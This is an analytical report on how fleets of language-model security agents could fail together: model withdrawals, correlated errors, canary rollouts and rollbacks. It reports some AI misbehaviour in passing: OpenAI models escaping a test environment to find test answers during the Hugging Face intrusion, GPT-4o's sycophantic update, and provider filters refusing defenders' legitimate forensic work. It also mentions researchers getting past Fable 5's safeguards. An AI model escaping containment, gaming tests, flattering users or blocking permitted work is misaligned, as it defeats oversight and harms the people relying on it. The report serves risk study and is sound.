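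In a blog post after the 2024 outage, Bassill argued that customers of hosted models mostly couldn't pin a model (stay on a particular version), and so had no known-good version to return to. Bassill promotes a rival product, EmilyAI, which runs on hardware at the customer's site, keeps each exact model file and can restore an older one with a single command.

Hosted services now offer more choice than Bassill described. In the summer of 2026, Copilot listed several versions of Anthropic's Claude models side by side. But on 31 July GitHub (2026) announced that it would withdraw at least six models from Copilot on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with limited exceptions. That gave customers about a month to move. A retirement date can itself cause a shared change, because everyone who waits until the last day switches at once.

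Pinning the model also doesn't prevent changes to the systems around it. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned with a stricter filter, so a customer who had selected that model would still have received the new filter. Faults in the hosting service can also affect a pinned model, making its answers worse without stopping them, as several did at Anthropic in 2025.

Fallback models help when the first choice fails. On 16 July 2026, a problem at a model provider caused errors in Copilot's Fable 5 service for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of about 31%. Other models were largely unaffected, and users could avoid the problem by selecting one of them or the Auto setting.

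Regional hosting protects against local failures. If a provider runs the same model in several places, a fire or power cut in one data centre doesn't have to stop it everywhere. Customers can also get Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. But GitHub's configuration change in June affected every region, and a legal order against a model applies whichever cloud runs it.

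### When two models disappeared

A US government order tested these precautions in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 p.m. New York time on 12 June, Anthropic received the order, which required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

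The order didn't mention American users, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. As in July 2024, the change reached the whole fleet at once.

Products that offered Fable 5 lost it almost immediately. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot the same day but kept the other Claude models running. *Duo* (2026), an incident report from GitLab, which also makes tools for programmers, describes high error rates for users who selected Fable 5 in its AI chat until engineers removed the model from the service. Users had to choose another model by hand. A programmer can do that easily, but an unattended security agent would need someone to have set up the switch in advance.

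About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) lists the chief executive of Sophos among them. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which supports part of the signatories' case but also suggests that defenders still had usable alternatives for that kind of work.

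The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that during the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A company that planned to switch from one provider's newest model to the other's might therefore have found both restricted, though older models remained available.

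No security agent is publicly known to have failed because of the withdrawal. But few companies can have come to rely on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. GitHub was still introducing it gradually and had left it off by default for business customers. An order to withdraw a model that security vendors had used for a year, and had written instructions and tests for, could do much more damage.

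### Losing every agent or misleading every agent

The June withdrawal stopped agents from working but didn't make them act wrongly. If a security agent stops, the endpoint software on each machine can still block known attacks, as SentinelOne's did when its cloud services failed in 2025. The immediate problem is a backlog of alerts. A company with 500 alerts a day, each taking an analyst 30 minutes, would need about 31 analysts on eight-hour shifts to replace its agents. Few companies would have that many, so most would check only the serious alerts.

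Agents that all act wrongly could do more harm and, like the antivirus products that misjudged files, would not produce the rising error rate that GitLab saw. For example, new instructions that made agents too suspicious could lead them to isolate healthy machines at many companies within an hour.

The same change can cause both kinds of failure in different products, as a faulty file did in Cloudflare's two proxies. A stricter safety filter might stop one vendor's agent with an error message and cause another vendor's agent to treat the missing answer as a sign that the alert is harmless.

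Switching to another model when one becomes unavailable can also lead agents to take wrong actions. If the harness switches at 2 a.m. to a model the security team has never tested, the agent can still isolate machines and disable accounts. A vendor could reduce this risk by limiting the agent to recommendations after an automatic switch, until someone has checked the new model on recent alerts. Responses would be slower in the meantime, but the agent would still sort the company's alerts.

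## Would agents that share a model make the same mistake?

Agents can fail together even when nobody has changed anything. If a language model tends to misread a certain kind of alert, every agent built on it may do the same. The danger depends on how often the agents make mistakes together, which statisticians measure as the correlation between their errors.

### How correlation changes the number of errors

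Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent, and one morning a suspicious-looking software update triggers the same kind of alert at all of them. Each agent has a 1% chance of reaching the wrong verdict. Over many such mornings, the average is 100 errors, whether or not the agents' errors are correlated. Correlation changes how far the number of errors on a single morning is likely to be from 100.

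With N agents, an error rate of p, and a correlation of r between any two agents' errors, the variance of the number of errors is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, plus r times that amount for each of the other N − 1 agents. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average. In this example, Np(1 − p) is 99.

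| Correlation r | Average errors | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Nearly always between 70 and 130 errors |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | Depends on what causes the correlation |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | No errors on 99 mornings in 100, and 10,000 on the other |

A correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors makes shared mistakes much more likely. If each agent errs with probability p and the correlation is r, then when one agent has erred, the chance that a given other agent has also erred is p + r(1 − p). With p at 1% and r at 0.1, that chance is 10.9%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

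In the July 2024 outage, the correlation between failures on exposed machines was close to r = 1. Nearly all of them crashed, whereas the four earlier releases had crashed none.

### Two fleets with the same correlation

Two fleets of agents can have the same error rate and the same correlation between agents' errors (r = 0.1) but very different chances of every agent failing at once.

In a common-shock model, like the earlier example of a bad change to a shared model, all the agents err together on one morning in 1,000. On other mornings, each agent errs independently about 0.9% of the time.

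In a beta model, the error rate varies from morning to morning because some mornings' alerts are harder than others, not because of a single shared fault. The rate follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. An average of 1% and an r of 0.1 require the curve's two parameters to be 0.09 and 8.91. The error rate is then below one in 10,000 on more than half of mornings, but occasionally it is very high.

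| | Common shock | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 agents err | 1 morning in 1,000 | About 1 in 40 |
| More than 5,000 err | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| All 10,000 err | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10³² |

The beta fleet has far more moderately bad mornings, but it will almost never fail completely. Knowing only that r is 0.1 is therefore not enough to decide whether to prepare for frequent trouble at a tenth of companies or a rare disaster at all of them. Real agents probably face both, because they share parts that can change suddenly and the alerts they handle vary in difficulty.

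### Why agents are less uniform than sensors

The Falcon sensor's code processed the same rule the same way every time. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so an agent run twice on the same alert can search for different evidence and reach different verdicts. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but its output can still vary because servers process requests in batches, and the arithmetic can round slightly differently from one batch to another. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

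Agents at different companies also see different logs. One company's records might show that its IT department installed a remote-administration tool last year, while another company has no record of installing it. The same model could then correctly judge the tool safe at the first company and wrongly flag it as malicious at the second.

These differences make a fleet-wide error less likely than a fleet-wide crash was in July 2024, but they don't make the agents' errors independent. Suppose one alert in 100 is of a kind that the model gets wrong 90% of the time, and the model errs on only 0.1% of the others. The average error rate is still about 1%, and each run still involves chance. But when an alert of the difficult kind reaches all 10,000 agents, about 9,000 of them err, compared with about ten on an ordinary alert. The correlation between any two agents' errors is about 0.8, which is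 much closer to the July 2024 crash than to independence.

Repeating the investigation three times and taking the majority verdict raises an agent's error rate on trap alerts from 90% to 97%. Majority voting reduces random errors, but it makes an error more frequent if the model already makes it on most runs.

An input that causes a shared model to err will produce simultaneous failures only if it reaches many agents at about the same time. Ordinary alerts arrive at different companies on different days, which gives people a chance to notice that the agents are making the same mistake. But an update to a widely used program could trigger the same alert at thousands of companies within an hour, and so could an attacker who sent them all the same crafted input.

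### Do different models make the same mistakes?

No published study seems to have measured r for security agents. The closest evidence comes from tests in which many models answered the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. The paper counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on the right answers. On the 71-model leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%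 by chance.

These percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so they aren't values of r. A security agent that can only call an alert malicious or harmless has only one wrong answer available, so two such agents always agree when both are wrong. For these agents, it is more useful to measure how often both misjudge the same alert.

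Some evidence suggests that models get the same questions wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one test failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, all 37 would have failed only about three of the same questions, even if each model had got 80% of the test wrong. Some of the 160 may have had a wrong answer key, and others were probably just very hard. But hard cases can also make models fail together, and security alerts presumably include some.

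Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants, which is a little closer to a security agent's work because each model must judge a messy document. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions had been unrelated. Similarly, a fleet of security agents could all dismiss the same unusual attack. The simulation doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

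### Does it matter which company made the model?

Kim and colleagues found that buying models from different companies slightly reduces shared mistakes. Two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer on the larger leaderboard, and about 2 points more likely on the smaller one. The job-applicant test showed no clear effect. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

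*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial trading. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied an asset's price, its true value, recent trends and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five answers from each model per scenario and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

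Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. In their data, averaging over more models could reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.5, because averaging can't reduce the variance below the average correlation times the variance of one model.

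This is a reason to doubt that different brands mean different behaviour, but not strong evidence that the company is irrelevant. The study used models from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The remainder of a trade isn't necessarily an error, since the model may have had a good reason for it. Kim and colleagues studied far more models and did find a company effect, so the effect most likely exists but is small compared with what capable models have in common.

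Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than which company made the model. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the responses using a file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The researchers shuffled the bytes of each text to estimate how much of the result came only from using the same characters. They removed that part and used the remainder to measure how differently two models write.

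They then tested the models on ten sets of unrelated questions, such as mathematics and science, asking each question five times. Pairs of models whose writing differed more were less likely to make the same errors. The association was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets. Shared error beyond chance was 48% lower in the fifth of pairs whose writing differed most than in the fifth whose writing was most similar.

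The measure is therefore useful for screening but a weak predictor for any particular pair of models. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, memory or logs, and they didn't test whether a team of dissimilar models performs better. They point out that a fair comparison of agents would have to cover their whole configuration, including instructions and tools.

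### When different models read the same false information

Shared information can also cause correlated errors, whichever models the agents use. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues put language-model traders in a simulated market with traders that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value, so agreement between models is helpful when they are right.

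The researchers then gave every model eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language-model traders, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in markets with only random traders. With neutral comments, every trade by the three models had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and to 54% and 42% for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

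Security agents also share sources, such as threat feeds, which are lists of known malicious addresses and files that companies distribute. A false entry in a popular feed could mislead agents from several vendors at once. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for agents that can check what they read. Its false comments all agreed, appeared in every round, and included instructions to trade on the lower value. A security agent could look for other evidence about a suspicious address, though only if its instructions and tools led it to.

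### Tests on security alerts

The most relevant test is in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network under attack and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents had to search the logs and either dismiss each alert or escalate it to a person. All the agents used the same model, but the researchers organised its work in five ways, one of which was to run several separate investigations and take the majority verdict.

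Every approach, including majority voting, missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. This is consistent with repeated runs sharing their errors, but it doesn't prove that they do, because voting also fails if most runs are wrong for unrelated reasons.

The investigation records show a more specific shared weakness. When an agent's searches returned nothing, it tended to treat the empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless. In these cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing or that the logs were incomplete.

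Because of this weakness, the kind of format change that CrowdStrike warns about could make many agents fail at once. If an update renamed a field in a widely used log format, searches for the old name would return nothing at every company that installed the update. Many agents might then dismiss real attacks in the same week, even though their model had not changed. Nobody has reported such a case.

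The test is a limited measure of fleet-wide risk. Two rules about failed web requests generated 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results mostly concern one kind of evidence. An attacker who scans a website triggers many similar alerts, and a security team may need only a few of them to notice the attack. The test also used a single simulated company, so it can't show how much agents at different companies would diverge because their logs differ.

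Agents that use different models can still make the same mistake if they share a prompt. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that gives the same prompt to Google's Gemini and several smaller models. The prompt states that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, and includes the last 25 events behind the alert, with the detailed contents of each cut to 400 characters. If the sign of an attack comes after the 400th character, none of the models will receive it.

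That system closes an alert when the model calls it harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter configuration. With a fixed threshold, a small shift in confidence across agents that share a model can cause a large change in how many alerts they close. If a model update raised the typical confidence on one kind of alert from 0.68 to 0.72, agents that had been leaving most of those alerts open would start closing most of them.

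### Hugging Face's refused requests

Agents can also fail together by refusing to work. In an attack that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for answers to a test they were taking.

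Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the company's defenders had trouble getting help from commercial models. They first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days.

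The disclosure didn't name the models that had refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face's later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work". Both came from one provider, so the case shows that a second model from the same provider may not be a useful backup. Other providers' models might not have refused.

Refusals like these could be highly correlated. A filter that blocks attack commands from one defender will probably block similar commands from others, and many defenders would submit them at once during a large attack. The agents would then stop helping when their owners needed them most. But Hugging Face could at least see that the models were refusing and look for another model.

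Language models also helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion by sorting its security data before the forensic work began. The refusals affected only one kind of task.

### Does a mix of models help?

A mix of models helps most against failures limited to one provider, such as an outage, a bad update or an overly strict filter. Hugging Face recovered because it could switch to a model with different restrictions. It advises other defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. It requires suitable hardware and trained staff, so it is easier for an AI company than for a small hospital.

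Mixing models helps less against mistakes that the models have in common. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 agents, the correlation between agents that use the same model was 0.1. Dividing that fleet equally between two models lowers the standard deviation from 315 to 223 if the two models' errors are unrelated, but only to 273 if the correlation between agents on different models is 0.05. With that correlation, adding more models cannot lower it below about 223, no matter how many companies supply them.

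A company can also have a second model check the first before taking a drastic action. If each model is wrong on 1% of alerts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one alert in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both will be wrong on about one in 900, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 200. At 0.5, the second model catches only about half of the first model's errors, instead of 99%. Preventing half of the wrongful isolations is still useful, but a company that assumed independence would greatly overestimate its protection.

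When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader gave less accurate models too much credit because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader. A checking agent could approve another agent's wrong verdict for the same reason.

A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it didn't always win the vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favours the best model, since a buyer may not know in advance which one it is, and legal questions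 are quite different from security alerts. Still, adding weaker models to a good one and taking a vote won't necessarily improve a company's results.

How models work together may matter more than how many there are. The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute warns of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that if agents defer to each other more under stress, their failures can become correlated even without a shared fault. Two different models are therefore a better check if each examines the evidence before seeing the other's verdict.

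The alert test gives some support to this advice. When Tsegai and colleagues had a model review its own verdicts in the same conversation, it corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct verdicts wrong. Another form of self-review corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it in a separate conversation, and a third acts as judge. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, using the same model as the other approaches. Part of the improvement came from sending more alerts to human analysts, 18.4% of the total compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

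That result suggests that a company should improve its agents' investigations before paying for a second model. But the better system was tested on the same 1,247 alerts that had exposed the failures guiding its design, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also can't protect against an outage or a refusal, because all its agents stop if their model does.

A security team can measure the benefit of mixing models by running two of them on the same past alerts, with known correct verdicts, and counting how often both are wrong. If each model errs on 1% of 10,000 alerts, both would be wrong on about 1 alert if their errors were independent, and on about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1. A test on a few hundred alerts would usually find no shared errors in either case, so it could give false confidence.

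## Would a staged rollout catch a bad agent update, and could the harm be undone?

A staged rollout would have stopped the July 2024 file because the first machines to load it would have crashed within minutes. A bad update to a language-model security agent may instead add a few wrong verdicts among thousands of correct ones, without crashing anything. If nobody notices them in the first group of customers, the vendor will send the update to everyone else.

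### Loud and silent failures

Software fails loudly when it stops or returns an error that a monitor can detect, and silently when it keeps producing wrong output that looks normal. GitHub's faulty configuration change in June 2026 caused a loud failure in which Copilot's chat models disappeared. An agent that isolates a healthy laptop fails silently, because the endpoint product reports a successful isolation.

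Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, recommends comparing the canary with a control, the part of the service still running the old version. A small canary is enough to detect critical failures, but detecting subtler problems takes more time or a larger canary. For a typical web service, the best measures are error codes and response times. These would miss the harm from an agent that misjudges alerts, because it can still answer quickly and without returning error codes.

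Engineers also have to measure each version separately, because an overall average can hide a bad release. In Google's example, a bad release fails 20% of its requests but handles 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. A bad agent update could change the average far less. If it raised the rate of wrongful isolations from 1% to 1.5% in a canary of 1% of the fleet, the fleet's average would rise from 1% to 1.005%.

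### How many decisions a canary needs

Suppose the old version of an agent wrongly isolates a machine in 1% of its decisions, and the vendor wants to know whether the new version does so more often. Let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new error rates. The number of decisions needed from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will show a difference between two equally good versions one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

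| New rate of wrongful isolations (old rate 1%) | Labelled decisions needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 100 |
| 5% | About 280 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1.1% | About 163,000 |

With 7,700 decisions from each version, the vendor would compare about 77 wrongful isolations with about 116. By contrast, a few crashed canary machines would have been enough to stop the July file. If a healthy machine has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing in any half-hour, the chance of three canary machines all crashing by coincidence in the same half-hour is about one in a trillion.

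Collecting the decisions could be quick. A vendor with 1,000 customers, each with 500 alerts a day, would get 5,000 decisions a day from a 1% canary and have enough in under two days. But someone must also work out which decisions were wrong. At 30 minutes each, labelling 7,700 decisions from each version would take 7,700 hours, or more than 960 eight-hour shifts.

The formula also requires the decisions to be independent. If one administration tool triggers 500 alerts at one company, the agent may get them all right or all wrong, and the vendor would learn little more from them than from a single alert. A 1% canary here contains only ten companies, so the vendor would need more than 7,700 decisions, preferably from a wider mix of customers.

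### Comparing both versions on the same alerts

A vendor can reduce the labelling by giving both versions the same alerts and letting only the old one act. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to language models modified to run faster or more cheaply. A question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, gives no evidence about which is better. The test therefore counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the new version gets more of them wrong than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues found that it could detect falls in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

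In the isolation example, suppose that only the new version makes a mistake on 0.7% of alerts, and only the old version does on 0.2%. The vendor would need only about 2,800 alerts. The versions would disagree about isolating a healthy machine on roughly 25 of them, and people would have to label only those cases and any disagreements over real attacks. Even if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, 7,700 shared alerts would produce only about 190 disagreements about healthy machines.

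This makes a small rise in wrongful isolations much easier to find than the first calculation suggests. But running a version without letting it act can't show everything its actions would do. If an update changed the isolation tool's default scope, as in the earlier example, both versions might make the same request, and the test would show no disagreement.

A test can also be inconclusive. Under *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, an update fails if the fall in success rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes only if the test found no significant fall and was large enough to have a good chance of finding one. Any other result is inconclusive. Testing on half an hour of alerts could easily give an inconclusive result, and a rollout that continues automatically unless an alarm sounds would then proceed as if the update had passed.

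### Who supplies the labels?

The vendor runs the rollout, but the customer usually knows whether an isolation was a mistake. A customer's analyst might recognise at once that the suspicious program belongs to the payroll department, while the vendor may have no record of it. A lifted isolation is therefore a useful sign that the agent was wrong, and the vendor can collect it without extra effort. It isn't proof, because analysts also lift isolations after cleaning an infected machine.

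The labels that show whether an agent acted correctly also arrive late. An agent may isolate a laptop on Friday night, and the laptop's owner may not complain until Monday. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studies this delay in conventional machine-learning models, which are simpler than language-model agents. Its system can check incoming data for corruption immediately, but it can't compare the accuracy of the old and new models until the labels arrive.

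Their results also show that delaying updates can do harm. They ran the system on 13 data streams and put every retrained model through a two-stage canary. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because the canary had delayed useful updates. A security vendor faces a similar trade-off if the new version of an agent detects an attack that the old one misses.

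Some warning signs can be measured without labels, such as the share of alerts that end in an isolation. Detecting a rise in this share from 3% to 3.5% takes about 20,000 decisions from each version, but a computer can count them. Someone still has to examine a sample, because the new version may be isolating more healthy machines or catching more intruders.

### Why missed attacks are harder to count

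If an agent wrongly isolates a machine, someone affected is likely to complain. But if it closes the alert for a real attack, the customer notices nothing wrong at first. The mistake may come to light weeks later, when stolen data appears online, or never.

Real attacks are also rare among alerts. Suppose one alert in 100 is a real attack, the old version misses 10% of them, and the new one misses 15%. Detecting that change takes nearly 700 real attacks, or about 70,000 alerts, for each version. A company with 500 alerts a day would need more than four months to collect that many for one version. Its staff would also have to search the closed alerts for missed attacks, which is work the agent was meant to save them.

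Giving both versions the same alerts also helps here, since staff can concentrate on attacks that one version would have escalated and the other dismissed. They won't find attacks that both versions missed, but those don't affect the comparison. A vendor can also replay recorded attacks whose right answers it already knows, as Tsegai and colleagues did in their test of 1,247 alerts. A replay can provide hundreds of attacks in a day but may not include techniques that attackers adopt later.

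### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Makers of general-purpose language models have already released silent faults to very large numbers of users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

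OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, much like a canary release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were affected. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but some of them wouldn't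 have used it in those few days.

A larger canary would probably not have helped, because user approval was the wrong way to measure this fault. A security vendor could make a similar mistake by judging a new agent on how rarely analysts overrule it, because an agent that wrote more persuasive explanations would score better even if its verdicts were worse.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The next case took longer to discover, partly because three faults overlapped. In August and early September 2025, bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models intermittently made their answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed version of the company's own account, gives the details:

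- Routing: from 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts.
- Corrupted output: from 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- Word selection: new code released at about the same time exposed an old bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. The model could lose its most probable next word.

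The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic doesn't say how many users the three faults affected in total.

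Anthropic already released changes to small canary groups first, and its engineers ran benchmarks and safety tests. The company says its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic thanked users in a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it identify the bugs.

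Engineers can quickly withdraw a bad change centrally only once they know which change is bad. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but the fix didn't reach every cloud service that offers Claude until 18 September. It reversed the change behind the corrupted output on 2 September. It reversed the word-selection code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after finding that users' complaints about the second model matched the bug.

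InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems can catch a fault that appears only on certain servers, which testing the model alone would miss.

### Another silent failure in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Claude Code got worse again, although the underlying models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the models:

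| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic intended the first change and told users about it, but misjudged how much they would mind. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug in the second. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the third change. When engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one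 test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the three changes affected.

The second fault would be especially worrying in a security agent. Claude Code kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. An agent with the same bug might isolate a server and then lose its record of the evidence against that server, or of the evidence that had cleared a neighbouring machine.

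Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable, and would test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately. These measures are sensible, and a broader set of tests helped find the shortest-lived of the three faults. But at first neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems users had reported, so complaints remained an important way of finding them. Anthropic has itself warned, in advice on testing agents, that teams without good evaluations have to wait for complaints and can't tell a real decline from noise.

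Customers can watch for some of these changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests a single word from a hosted model and records the probabilities of the possible answers. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

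The test can't show whether a change made the model worse. It also wouldn't have found the faults of spring 2026, because they were in Claude Code, not in the service other companies use to access the models. Similarly, a security vendor's customers couldn't use the test to detect a change in the vendor's own instructions to the model.

### Restoring the model doesn't undo its actions

Once engineers have identified a bad update, the vendor can restore the earlier model or instructions centrally, without the technician visits to each computer that were needed in July 2024. A rollback can still go wrong. In one outage OpenAI describes, reversing a faulty configuration restored service, but a bug in the deployment system then caused a second period of errors for users.

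Restoring an earlier model doesn't undo the actions the agent has already taken. Laptops that the faulty version isolated are not automatically reconnected, just as correcting Webroot's rule in 2017 did not bring back the files it had quarantined. Some responses are much easier to reverse than others.

| Response | How staff reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | Lift the isolation remotely, usually in minutes | Lost working time; failures in services that needed the machine |
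| Disabling an account | Re-enable it, if an administrator can still log in | Missed automatic jobs, such as backups |
| Quarantining a file | Restore it from quarantine | Failures while the file was missing |
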